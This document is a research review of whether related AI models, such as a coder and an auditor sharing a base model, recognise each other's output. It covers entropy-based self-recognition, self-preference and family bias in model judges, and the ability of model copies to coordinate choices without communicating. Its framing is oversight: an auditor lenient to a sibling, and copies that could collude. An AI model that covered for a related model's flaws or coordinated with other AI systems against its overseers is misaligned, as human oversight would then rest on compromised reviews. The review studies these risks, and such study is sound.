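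Text is on-policy for a model if the model generated it, and off-policy if it came from elsewhere. (In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions.) Chat replies differ from web pages in many ways besides authorship, so G. and Lindsey also ran a closer comparison. Five models trained to follow instructions (instruct models) each answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then read all five sets of answers.

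Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. This can't be because one model wrote the most predictable prose, since all the models would then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. Presenting the text as the assistant's turn in a conversation lowered entropy further, but Llama still had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' when the text appeared as a user's message or without any chat formatting.

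Llama's base model showed no such gap. Its entropy was about the same on its instruct descendant's answers as on answers from unrelated models. This is the closest the study comes to testing relatives, and the shared pretraining was not enough to make the descendant's text stand out. However, the result covers only one pair in one direction, and a base model might show no such gap whatever text it reads.

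The effect also grew steadily with model size, from zero in instruct models with around 2 billion weights to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. A firm that built its specialist models from a small base model might therefore see no effect.

### Surprise, and why reports don't depend on it

Reading its own words can make a model more certain, and G. and Lindsey traced part of this effect to surprise. The surprise of a token is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 1% has 4.6. When a model samples its own next token, the average surprise is by definition the entropy, H, of its predictions for that token. A token with S greater than H is therefore more surprising than average for a token the model samples at that point.

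The researchers took a fixed passage, added one token and measured the change in entropy at the next position. They repeated this with tokens ranging from the likeliest to quite unlikely ones. The relative change roughly followed a straight line:

ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β.

Here a measures how strongly entropy reacts to excess surprise, and β is the change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected. The value of a was similar in every setting. β was close to zero for the base model and for the instruct model reading web text, but strongly negative for the instruct model in chat format. In a chat, then, the model becomes more certain after an ordinary token, and only an unusually surprising one makes it less certain. Such surprising tokens are rare in a model's own text but keep appearing in another model's.

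An intervention supported this account. G. and Lindsey found the directions in the model's activations that tracked surprise and pushed the activations along them. Pushing towards high surprise raised the model's entropy, and pushing towards low surprise reduced it. They present this account as only part of the explanation, because a model might also respond to features of its own style or to the character it usually plays.

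G. and Lindsey tested whether a model consults the same signal when asked whether it wrote something. They had Llama answer a question and then judge whether a person had written the opening of the answer for it. Instruct models usually settle on a topic before producing a word when they receive an open request such as "Think of a food", and Llama appeared to compare the opening with that stored choice.

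To check, the researchers replaced Llama's internal record of the request with its record of a request about a particular food, such as haggis. Llama then reported that someone else had started its answer, although it had chosen the topic freely. The researchers also tried the opposite replacement on five topics where Llama had reliably noticed an inserted opening. Swapping in a record that matched the opening cut Llama's estimated probability of an insertion to below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth.

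The replacement still worked when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. They also split its effect into a part along the surprise and entropy directions, which left the verdict unchanged, and a remainder, which reproduced the full effect. Llama's explicit report therefore relied on a different mechanism from the one that lowers its entropy. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check of a text against the model's earlier intentions.

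The auditor couldn't perform this check on the coder's program, because the auditor never intended to write it. A copy of the coder that opened the file in a fresh conversation couldn't either. Both would have to judge from the text, a task that models did poorly on in most of the earlier tests.

### When recognition appears in training

The developers of the OLMo-3 model with 32 billion weights published versions from several stages of its training: the base model, supervised fine-tuning (imitation training), preference training and reinforcement learning. To see when the entropy effect appeared, G. and Lindsey compared each version's entropy on its own text with its entropy on text from the five unrelated instruct models.

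| Version of OLMo-3 32B | Own text shown as the assistant's turn | Own text shown as a user's message or without chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower entropy than on others' text | Higher entropy than on others' text |
| After preference training | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the gap widening most here |

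After supervised fine-tuning alone, the effect depended on the label that marks a turn as the assistant's. An auditor would normally receive the coder's program as material to review, not as its own turn. An auditor with only supervised fine-tuning might therefore fail to recognise even its own code, while one that had gone through preference training might recognise it. This evidence comes from a single series of models, and another developer's training could produce a different order.

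The effect didn't require training a model on its own output. In OLMo, supervised fine-tuning and preference training were enough to produce it, though both used text from other sources. G. and Lindsey suggest that training only the assistant's side of conversations could start a feedback loop. The model would become more confident in that role, making its own replies less surprising to it, which would increase its confidence further.

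### One set of weights, many characters

A model's own text is also less familiar to it when it reads under a different persona from the one it wrote under. G. and Lindsey had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write under eight personas, set only by a system prompt, and then read the results under each of the eight. Entropy was lowest when the reading and writing personas matched, and lowest of all when both were the default Assistant, the helpful character that chat training produces. The weights were identical throughout, so the change in persona alone caused the difference. The base model showed a much weaker version of the pattern.

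The weights mattered too. When all five instruct models wrote as pirates, or all wrote as scientists, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text.

A companion paper, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), asked Llama whether it had written a one-sentence news summary. As the default Assistant, Llama gave a probability of about 0.85 for its own summaries and close to zero for human ones. This is much better than the yes-or-no results of Bai and colleagues, though G. tested a single model on about 30 summaries of each kind. The Assistant also gave about as high a probability for a base model's summaries as for its own, perhaps because it could have written something similar.

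The model was less consistent at recognising text it had written as other characters. The probability that it identified a summary as its own was 0.89 for those it had written as a librarian, but only 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate. As the Assistant, it was less likely to identify a persona's text as its own when that persona's activations were further from the Assistant's. If prompts can make such a large difference, copies of one model in sufficiently different roles might fail to recognise one another.

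Recognition between characters could also be lopsided. As a pirate, Llama claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. For the more distinctive characters, the best guide to these judgments was the difference

H(Assistant, text) − H(reader, text),

where each term is the model's average entropy as it reads the text in that character. A pirate tended to claim a text if it was less uncertain about the text than the Assistant would have been. Among 23 possible characters to compare against, the Assistant was one of the three best in seven cases out of eight. G. suggests that the model is weighing its present character against the Assistant as the likely alternative author, but regards this as speculation.

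These results suggest that the "self" a model recognises comes largely from post-training. The entropy gap was missing from the base models, appeared once OLMo learned to play an assistant, and was largest when the model read and wrote as its default character. Pretraining may still contribute. The five models that wrote as pirates differed in both pretraining and post-training, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

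### What this predicts for siblings

No published experiment appears to have compared how a fine-tuned model judges its own text, a known sibling's and an unrelated model's. G. and Lindsey compared each OLMo version with models from other families, but not with other OLMo versions. St. Amand and colleagues leave open whether "self" means the same instance, the same family or something else, and Choi and colleagues leave open the question of fine-tuned variants.

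The surprise mechanism does make a prediction. At any point in the coder's program, let c be the coder's probabilities for the next token and let b be the auditor's. The coder draws the token from c, so the auditor's surprise exceeds its own entropy on average by

H(c) + D(c‖b) − H(b).

D(c‖b) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as the auditor gives less probability to tokens that the coder favours. The whole expression is zero for an exact copy reading in the same context, but it can be positive or negative for a sibling.

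Suppose the coder gives 90% to one token and 10% to another. If the auditor gives them 10% and 90%, its surprise exceeds its entropy by about 1.76 nats on average, and it should respond to the coder's text as unfamiliar. If the auditor instead gives them 60% and 40%, its surprise is about 0.12 nats below its entropy on average. The coder's text would then make the auditor's predictions more certain, much as its own text does. By this mechanism, the auditor could respond to a sibling's program as familiar even where their predictions differ, as long as it rarely gave high probability to a token other than the one in the program.

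A sibling's text should therefore usually be more surprising to a model than its own text and less surprising than an unrelated model's, but a common base model doesn't guarantee this. If an auditor's predictions had moved as far from the coder's as Code Llama's did from Llama 2's, an unrelated model's programs might be less surprising to the auditor than the coder's.

When the siblings' training diverged should matter too. Specialists adapted lightly from one chat model would inherit the same Assistant, and each might respond to the other's text much as it does to its own. Specialists built separately from the base model would not share an Assistant, and the result for Llama's base model gives little reason to expect shared pretraining to make up for this. The persona results suggest that a specialist with a very distinctive manner could become unrecognisable to its sibling, though it might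 still recognise the sibling's text. But those personas came from prompts, and fine-tuning might change the default character that a model uses as its reference.

Researchers could test these predictions with public models. For example, they could show the instruction-following and reasoning versions of OLMo-3-7B their own answers, each other's, and those of unrelated models of similar quality. The effect may be faint at 7 billion parameters, so a larger pair would be better. The test would also need texts that resemble the specialists' work, because answers to general questions might hide the differences that specialist training creates.

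## Do models favour the output of their relatives?

An auditor may be lenient towards a relative's program even if it can't tell who wrote it. Models that grade other models' work, known as judges, often give a relative's output more credit than unrelated judges do. The difference is usually a few percentage points, though some judges show none and a few show a large one. In the most informative experiment for siblings, judges favoured models that had learned from the judges' answers but shared no weights with them.

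### Deserved and harmful preference

A model that prefers its own programs may be right that they are better. Self-preference is harmful only when the judge picks its own answer and the other one is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates the two cases by using maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks with checkable answers. Each of 11 judges compared its own answers with those of seven other models.

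When the strong models chose their own answers, those answers were usually right. On maths questions where exactly one of two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the times it chose its own. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. A judge that answered 95 of 100 questions correctly and always chose its own answer would be right 95% of the time without catching any of its five mistakes. The 86% is the more worrying figure for an auditor, whose job is to catch mistakes.

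Even that figure doesn't establish favouritism, because a model that got a question wrong may be a poor judge of anybody's answer to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They measured how likely a judge was to choose its own wrong answer over a right one, then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the difference can be due to authorship:

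bias = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer).

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with a control for how often a judge picks other models' wrong answers. If a judge picks those 45% of the time and its own wrong answers 50% of the time, its bias is 5 points, not 50. The control removed 89.6% of the harmful self-preference, and half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect. The remaining self-preference was most consistent in the larger Qwen2.5 models. On a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0%, 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

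A study of siblings would need the same control. If the coder and the auditor learned the same misconception in pretraining, the auditor will approve the resulting bug in anyone's program. To test for favouritism, researchers would therefore have to compare how the auditor judges the same bug in its sibling's program and in an unrelated model's.

### Does recognition cause self-preference?

Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. When GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were fine-tuned to recognise their own summaries, their preference for those summaries rose roughly linearly with recognition. The same happened when the models were trained on one set of news articles and tested on another.

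The researchers tried to rule out other explanations. Versions of the models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths or vowel counts of two summaries, fell on the same line. The training had also not improved the models' own summaries, since judges slightly preferred those written before it. In a separate test, the researchers labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to favouring the summary labelled with their own name.

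Panickssery and colleagues caution that a correlation doesn't prove the causal claim. Later studies found the same correlation in models without recognition training. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether programs passed particular tests, then ran the tests. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failing programs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no bias. Among the judges' own programs, the ratio was 1.88 for those they claimed as theirs and 0.72 for those they didn't.

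A model's opinion of a text could also influence whether it claims to have written it. In the security-question test by Davidson and colleagues, models tended to claim whichever answer they thought best. A judge that mistakenly thinks a program is good might therefore both pass it and claim to have written it. The original summary experiment also looks weaker with the control for poor judging. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated it, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries. That rerun did not include the versions with recognition training, so the linear relationship may still hold for them. It is much less clear how much recognition contributes in an ordinary model.

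### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether judges favour models that have learned from them. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a base model, Mistral-7B, separately on each set of answers. They did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. The three students of each base are siblings in the strict sense, because they began with the same weights and differ only in their teacher.

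The three teachers then served as judges. They compared the students' answers to two standard sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. Let W(i, j) be the share of comparisons that the student of model i wins when model j is the judge, and let A(i, j) be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The preference leakage score for two models is

PLS(i, j) = ½ [ (W(i, i) − A(i, j)) / A(i, j) + (W(j, j) − A(j, i)) / A(j, i) ].

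Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. Its win rate under its own teacher is a fifth higher than its 50% average. The same is true of Gemini's student, which wins the other 40% and 60%, so the score is 20%. If both judges had given GPT-4o's student 70%, the score would be zero, because the judges would agree that it was better.

With the Mistral students, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. If the students were equally good and the judges equally biased, this would mean each judge gave its own student about 62% of the wins. With the Qwen students, the score was similar, at 27.9%. Llama and Gemini also favoured their own students, with scores of 16.4% for the Mistral students and 21.9% for the Qwen students. But for GPT-4o and Llama the scores were −0.1% and 1.7%, so these two judges barely differed over whose student was better,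 perhaps because the students had learned similar habits from the two models' answers.

Li and colleagues then took the Mistral models trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini, and varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote those answers.

| Link between the judge and the writer of the training answers | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers, and reused the same prompts for the new student | 19.3% |
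| The writer had learned from the judge's answers, and used different prompts for the new student | 22.3% |
| The same series, such as GPT-4o as writer and GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 8.9% |
| The same family but a different series, such as GPT-4o as writer and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, the judge's habits reached one Mistral model through another, with little loss of effect. Merely belonging to the same model family had a much smaller effect, and judges from an older series of the same family hardly favoured the students at all.

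The score also depended heavily on how the student learned. The 23.6% came from imitation training. The score fell to 5.2% when students learned from teachers' preferences between pairs of answers, and to −2.7% when they saw four of a teacher's answers in the prompt, with no change to their weights. The effect grew with the share of the training data that a teacher had written, with no clear threshold below which it vanished. Replacing only some of the teacher's examples with human ones would therefore reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

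None of these judges shared weights with the students, and the student that GPT-4o favoured had started from the same Mistral-7B weights as the one it marked down. Li and colleagues also trained a classifier, based on the small language model BERT, to tell which of three students had written an answer. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Imitating different teachers had made the siblings easy to tell apart and led judges to favour different ones. A judge's preference can thus depend more on a model's fine-tuning data than on the weights it shares with its siblings.

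This differs from subliminal learning, in which preferences passed through unrelated text mainly between models with a common base. Here the students learned from answers with visible habits of style and layout, which they could pick up from any teacher, whatever its base. But both students in every comparison had the same base, so the experiment can't show how much a judge favours a student just for sharing its base. Testing that would require a judge built from Mistral-7B to compare a Mistral student with an equally good student built from another base.

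The judges favoured their students' texts but could not reliably identify them. When asked whether a text came from their student, or which of two texts did, they were right between 30% and 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge can therefore favour its student's text without recognising it, at least in a way that it can report. It might still respond to familiar text without this showing in its answers about authorship, as Llama did when its own text made it more certain. Either way, asking the auditor whether it recognises the coder's work would be a poor test of bias.

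The source of the firm's training examples therefore matters as well as its choice of base model. If an early version of the auditor wrote example programs for the coder to imitate, the finished auditor might favour the coder's work even if the two had different base models. If separate human teams wrote the examples for each specialist, the specialists would not have this link.

### Style and agreement

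A judge might favour a text because its style is familiar or because its content matches what the judge would have written. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, used copies to try to separate these reasons. Each judge compared its own answers with those of other models. The questions were multiple-choice questions about long passages, and each answer included an option and a short explanation.

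First they replaced two words of the judge's explanation with synonyms. Judges became worse at recognising their own answers and better at rejecting them when they were wrong. Mistral Small, for example, chose the right answer over its own wrong one 33.5% of the time, up from 26.8%, and three other models improved by about three points. The changes probably hadn't just made the answers worse, because judges reacted much more strongly to altered words in their own answers than in other models', and 30 human annotators saw no difference in quality.

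Mistral Small's result is hard to explain by recognition. Its recognition score was 8.3% before the swap and 7.1% after, yet it improved more than the three models that recognised themselves far more often. Swapping the two words may have mattered because it made the text less familiar, whether or not the judge could identify its source.

The result was similar for code. Mahbub and Feng had an outside model restyle programs written by two Llama judges without changing what the programs did. When Llama-3.3-70B compared its own faulty programs with correct ones by GPT-3.5 Turbo, it chose the correct program 22.7% of the time before the restyling and 54.6% after. Llama-3.1-70B improved less, and did not improve at all against some models.

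Mahbub and Feng tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected this to reduce self-preference further, but recognition and harmful self-preference both rose. Mahbub and Feng concluded that the judges could no longer go by style and were favouring the answer they agreed with. They called this shared belief. The paraphrasing could also have weakened the other model's argument, and the human check they describe covered synonym swaps, not paraphrases.

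They then swapped the explanations so that style and belief favoured different options. Each judge now saw its own wrong option defended in the other model's words, and the correct option defended in its own. The three stronger judges moved towards the correct option, so a familiar explanation could outweigh their earlier opinion. The two weaker judges favoured their wrong option more strongly than before. However, strong models may write more persuasive explanations, which would produce the same pattern without any preference for a familiar style.

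Li and colleagues found that style plays a part in preference leakage too. They had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove style, format or wording, one at a time. For GPT-4o and a newer Gemini judge, removing style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing format cut it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, each of these changes removed less than a quarter of the effect. The judges may have been responding to a combination of surface features, or to the content that remained.

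The bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming. An auditor might therefore be fairly impartial about whether a program returns the right number, but less impartial about whether its design is sound. Many security flaws are design problems, since the program works as intended until somebody attacks it.

### Family bias

In most research on judges, the closest match to sibling models is models from the same family, although these often have separate pretraining runs. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compare answers from all four. They used two model sizes from each family, and no judge rated its own text.

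They had to avoid mistaking good answers for favouritism. If P(j, f) is the average support that a judge from family j gives to answers from family f, the obvious measure would compare the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for everyone else. That gives 16 points, but mostly because Qwen's answers were better. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers the same and changed the judge:

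lift(f) = P(f, f) − the average of P(j, f) over the other three judges.

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other judges gave them 54.4%, a lift of 7.6 points. The Yi judge gave Yi's weaker answers 49.7% and the others gave them 42.1%, so the lift was the same. The lift was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, and the average was 6.7. The effect did not shrink when the analysis included human verdicts on the answers' quality.

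The true effect could be larger, because the study counted a case as a tie whenever a judge named a different winner after the order of the answers changed. This happened in 55.4% of cases. Among the consistent verdicts, the average lift was 21.1 points, though Awuni and colleagues warn that those cases are not a representative sample.

A judge gave each token of its own family's text about twice the probability it gave to tokens from other families. When the analysis controlled for these probabilities, the statistical effect of belonging to the same family fell by 61%. This fits the surprise mechanism, which doesn't require a model to know who wrote a text. It doesn't prove that predictability causes the favouritism, since a shared habit could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing. Pombal and colleagues also found that judges over-credited their own programs even among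 the texts they found most predictable, so predictability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The judges in Pombal and colleagues' study differed widely. When GPT-5 checked programs against tests they had failed, it wrongly passed those by gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, about 12 times as often as those by unrelated models. For its own programs the ratio was 20. GPT-5 got 97% of its verdicts right overall, so these ratios are multiples of a low error rate. On the same task, the two Claude judges' ratios for their relatives were 1.6 and 1.7. But on medical answers, both Claude judges and both Llama judges were stricter with their relatives than with other models.

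Other comparisons are just as mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large Gemma and Llama judges favoured their smaller relatives by 3.8% and 2.6%, while a Qwen judge marked its relatives down by 2.8%. Judges built on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 showed no consistent bias towards their own families in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). A shared design doesn't guarantee favour either. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) compared models that write one token at a time with diffusion models, which refine many tokens at once. Two of its six judges marked down models of their own type.

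Some models that handle images come closer to being siblings, because their developers built them on language models from one family. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), four such models built on Qwen judged one another, and the judge leaned towards its relative in 9 of the 12 judge-relative pairings. That is weak evidence, since a fair coin tossed 12 times would land heads at least nine times about 7% of the time. Another judge, LLaVA-1.5, tended to favour its two successors, which inherited much of its training pipeline. They can't have inherited its exact weights, because both were smaller.

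### What siblings would keep

Style is probably the easier of the two for siblings to lose. The Mistral students began with the same weights, but imitating different teachers gave them distinct styles. If the firm trained its coder on terse professional code and its auditor on long security reports, each model's writing might not be especially familiar to the other. If the firm instead adapted both lightly from one chat model, they would keep more of its style and more of the bias that comes with it.

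Shared belief seems more likely to survive fine-tuning, because most of what the specialists know comes from pretraining. The image-reading Llama model and the text model it was built on still gave the same wrong answers after different training. Shared errors affect judging too. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often pairs of models, drawn from a set of 18, failed the same questions than the questions' difficulty would predict. It gave extra weight to shared failures on easy questions, which are less likely to happen by chance. A judge's approval tended to be less reliable for models that shared more of its errors, with a rank correlation of 0.51 on multiple-choice questions and 0.44 on mathematics.

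Models without a common ancestor also shared errors. Kuai and colleagues found strong links within families, particularly Llama, but also between recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models. They could not identify the cause, which might be similar training data. An auditor from another company might therefore share the coder's misconceptions.

Specialist training might correct some shared beliefs. An auditor trained on thousands of real security flaws should disagree with the coder about those flaws, even if their general knowledge is similar. It would be most likely to share the coder's mistakes on topics its specialist training never covered, such as an unusual file format or how customers use the software. This is an inference, because none of these studies had two specialists from one base model judge each other's work.

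The distinction affects what the firm can do about the bias. Having an unrelated model restyle the coder's programs before review might remove a preference for familiar style with little effort. It wouldn't fix a flaw that the auditor mistakes for good code, and if Mahbub and Feng are right, it could make the auditor rely more on that mistaken judgement. To catch such a flaw, the firm would need evidence that doesn't depend on the auditor's judgement, such as a test that the program fails.

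## How often do copies of one model choose the same option without talking?

Two models that need to make the same choice without communicating have a harder task than an auditor that goes easy on familiar-looking code, because each must choose before it sees what the other did. Economists study this problem with pure coordination games, which researchers have recently run on language models. With a reward for matching, copies of one model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. One of the experiments included models that are probably siblings, but the researchers didn't analyse those pairs separately.

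### A game that payoffs can't settle

Suppose the coder and the auditor must each name a whole number from 1 to 100, and both earn a reward if they name the same one. Each of the 100 possible matches is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player could do better by changing only its own answer. But every match earns the same reward, so the rewards give a player no reason to prefer 50 to 37. Players who considered only the rewards would have to pick at random, and they would match 1% of the time.

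People do much better than this. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) note in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that people often converge on 1, 50 or 100 because these numbers stand out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, distinguished several ways an option can stand out.

An option has primary salience for a player if the player would say it anyway. Two players who both think of 7 first will match without trying. An option has secondary salience if a player expects the other to think of it. An auditor that would normally say 42 might say 7 because it believes the coder will. An option has Schelling salience if something about the problem makes it stand out, such as 1 for being the smallest number, or the Eiffel Tower as a place to meet in Paris. Players can settle on such an option even if neither would have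 thought of it first.

Primary salience requires shared habits, which siblings have to the extent that fine-tuning hasn't changed their original habits. Secondary salience requires each model to predict its partner's habits fairly accurately. Schelling salience requires only that both models identify the same distinctive feature, so it could work just as well between unrelated models.

To measure matching, let p(r) be the probability that one player gives answer r, and q(r) the probability that the other does. If they choose independently, their agreement rate is

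A = Σ p(r) q(r),

the inner product of the two sets of probabilities. A model that names Paris 80% of the time and Tokyo 20% of the time will match a copy of itself in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of rounds. Paired with an unrelated model that always names Paris, it will match in 80%. A copy is therefore not always a model's best partner, and a more predictable stranger can be a better one.

### Sixteen models and 301 people

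Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough test so far in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. In November 2025 they put 12 open questions to 16 language models and 301 people in the United States. The questions asked for an athlete, a car manufacturer, a city, a colour, a disease, a flower, a food, a shape, a letter, a month, a positive number and a character trait. Players didn't choose from a list, so no option could stand out because of its position.

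Each person took part in one of three treatments. In the picking treatment, participants could give any valid answer. In the coordination treatment, they earned a reward only if they gave the same answer as a randomly chosen partner, and in the divergence treatment, only if they gave a different one. People could earn a one-dollar bonus, while the models only read a description of the reward. Each model answered every question 50 times per treatment, in separate sessions with no shared memory. The prompt described the partner only as "another LLM".

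The picking treatment shows how often players match by habit, and the change in agreement between it and the other treatments shows how far they adjust in order to match or differ. Ballestero and colleagues call the first primary monoculture and the second strategic monoculture. The table gives average agreement rates over the 12 questions.

| Players | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
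| Copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Copies with no reason to match still chose the same option 58% of the time, almost twice as often as people who were paid to match. Most of the copies' success at coordination may therefore come from having the same default answers. Different models also shared many defaults. In *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a small forum experiment with models from five developers, DeepSeek and Grok both answered "The funniest joke" with the same joke. Their answers were more than 400 characters long and nearly identical.

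The table probably understates how much the reward changed the models' behaviour, because the coordination prompt told models to think thoroughly and the picking prompt didn't. When Ballestero and colleagues added this instruction to the picking prompt for 14 of the models, copies matched 45% of the time, down from 57%, so thinking by itself seems to have made copies less likely to match. The same 14 models averaged 73% in the coordination treatment, so the reward raised their matching rate by about 28 points, not 16.

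Three models matched their copies less often when rewarded for matching. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 89% to 79%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4 fell by a few points each. Their immediate choices were already very uniform, and deliberation may have made them less so. By contrast, copies of an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model matched in only 39% of rounds, which was not significantly better than people. All 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

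The reward also changed which answers the models gave. In the picking treatment, 37% of their numbers were 7 and 33% were 42. In the coordination treatment, 79% were 1, up from 6%. Two answers drawn at random from all the models' responses would have matched about 26% of the time in the picking treatment and 65% in the coordination treatment. A model that only predicted its partner's first thought should have said 7, so the move to 1 looks like Schelling salience.

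Two models trying to choose the same option can also fail when more than one option is a sensible Schelling point. When models in the coordination treatment were asked for a letter, half of the responses were E, the most common letter in English text, and 46% were A, presumably because it comes first.

Ballestero and colleagues also had another model classify the players' written reasoning. The share of responses with strategic reasoning, such as predicting the partner's choice or looking for a focal answer, was 68 points higher in the coordination treatment than in the picking treatment, but agreement was only 14 points higher. Evidently, a model can reason at length about its partner and still give the answer it would have given anyway. Coordination didn't require written reasoning, either. GPT-4o wrote none in the coordination treatment, yet its copies matched in 74% of rounds, compared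 with 54% for picking.

### When copies need to choose differently

Some kinds of collusion require the partners to make different choices. For example, two companies' negotiators who wanted to divide up suppliers would have to avoid approaching the same one. Copies were bad at this, and chose the same option in 27% of the rounds in which they were supposed to differ.

Only chance can make two copies with the same prompt answer differently. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, its copies will win every coordination game and lose every divergence game. Gemma 3 27B came close to this, as its copies agreed 92% of the time in coordination games and 93% of the time in divergence games. The other models averaged 23% agreement in divergence games.

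The models could list enough alternatives to choose more randomly than they did. When the researchers asked 14 of them to list 100 valid answers (or all the answers, for months and letters) and then choose one at random, copies matched only 12% of the time. Without instructions, the models often failed to use this strategy. Models that reason at length before answering were better at diverging. Averaged across models, copies agreed 17% of the time for the ten reasoning models and 44% for the other six. The two groups were much closer in the coordination treatment, at 70% and 76%.

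The researchers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Raising it made copies better at choosing different options and worse at choosing the same one, and lowering it had the opposite effect. Differences in training could create a similar trade-off for siblings. A coder and an auditor whose training made them behave differently might choose the same option less often than copies do but divide a task between them more easily.

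### Knowing the partner, and playing a part

Recognising a partner should help a model predict what that partner will choose. To test how much, Ballestero and colleagues told the models they were playing against a person "using an identical copy of you". Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points in the coordination treatment and fell by 2.0 points in the divergence treatment. Both changes helped the models and were statistically significant, but they were far smaller than the differences between copies and unrelated models. Telling the models they faced an ordinary person raised agreement by 0.9 points, which could have been chance.

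The models' written reasoning mentioned the copy, and in the coordination treatment it focused less on predicting the partner's first thought and more on finding a focal answer, but their answers mostly stayed the same. One explanation is that a model has no better basis for predicting "another LLM" than its own habits, so it was already treating its partner much like a copy.

On questions like these, then, a model would gain very little from recognising its sibling. Recognition might matter more if the siblings shared an arbitrary habit that other models lacked, such as a preference for some odd word. A model that knew who its partner was would then know whether to rely on the habit.

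Prompts made a larger difference. Ballestero and colleagues gave the models personas based on the age, gender, ethnicity, education and occupation of 50 of their human participants, chosen at random, so two players could have identical weights but different prompts. These players agreed significantly less often than copies without personas in all three treatments, which brought the models closer to people. They still matched more often than people when matching was the aim, and differed less often when it wasn't. Between different models, personas reduced matching but didn't make divergence easier.

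A short biography was therefore enough to weaken coordination between copies with identical weights. A firm that prompted copies to act as coder and auditor might see a similar effect. However, the personas described members of the public, and a job description could change a model's choices more or less than a biography did.

### Two pairs that are probably siblings

The 16 models include two pairs whose names suggest a shared base model: Microsoft's Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and a DeepSeek model listed as "DS-Llama-70B". The list of models doesn't show which weights the later model in each pair started from. Ballestero and colleagues plot every pair's agreement rate in a heatmap, but their text and tables don't include the rates for these two pairs, and they don't compare related models with unrelated ones.

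The published figures for copies do at least put a ceiling on how often such a pair could match. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σ p(r) q(r) ≤ √(Σ p(r)²) · √(Σ q(r)²).

Each sum on the right is the rate at which copies of one model match each other. Two different models therefore can't match more often than the geometric mean of their two rates, and the same limit applies to averages over the 12 questions. The limits below are approximate because the rates for copies are estimates.

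| Players | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of Phi-4 | 69% | 65% | 28% |
| Copies of Phi-4-Reasoning | 59% | 74% | 24% |
| Ceiling for Phi-4 with Phi-4-Reasoning | 64% | 69% | 26% |
| Copies of Llama 3.3 | 68% | 81% | 32% |
| Copies of DS-Llama-70B | 37% | 74% | 21% |
| Ceiling for Llama 3.3 with DS-Llama-70B | 50% | 77% | 26% |

In the coordination treatment, the upper bounds are too high to show whether either pair is above or below the 52% average for two different models. There is no lower bound, because two models can each be very consistent and still favour different answers.

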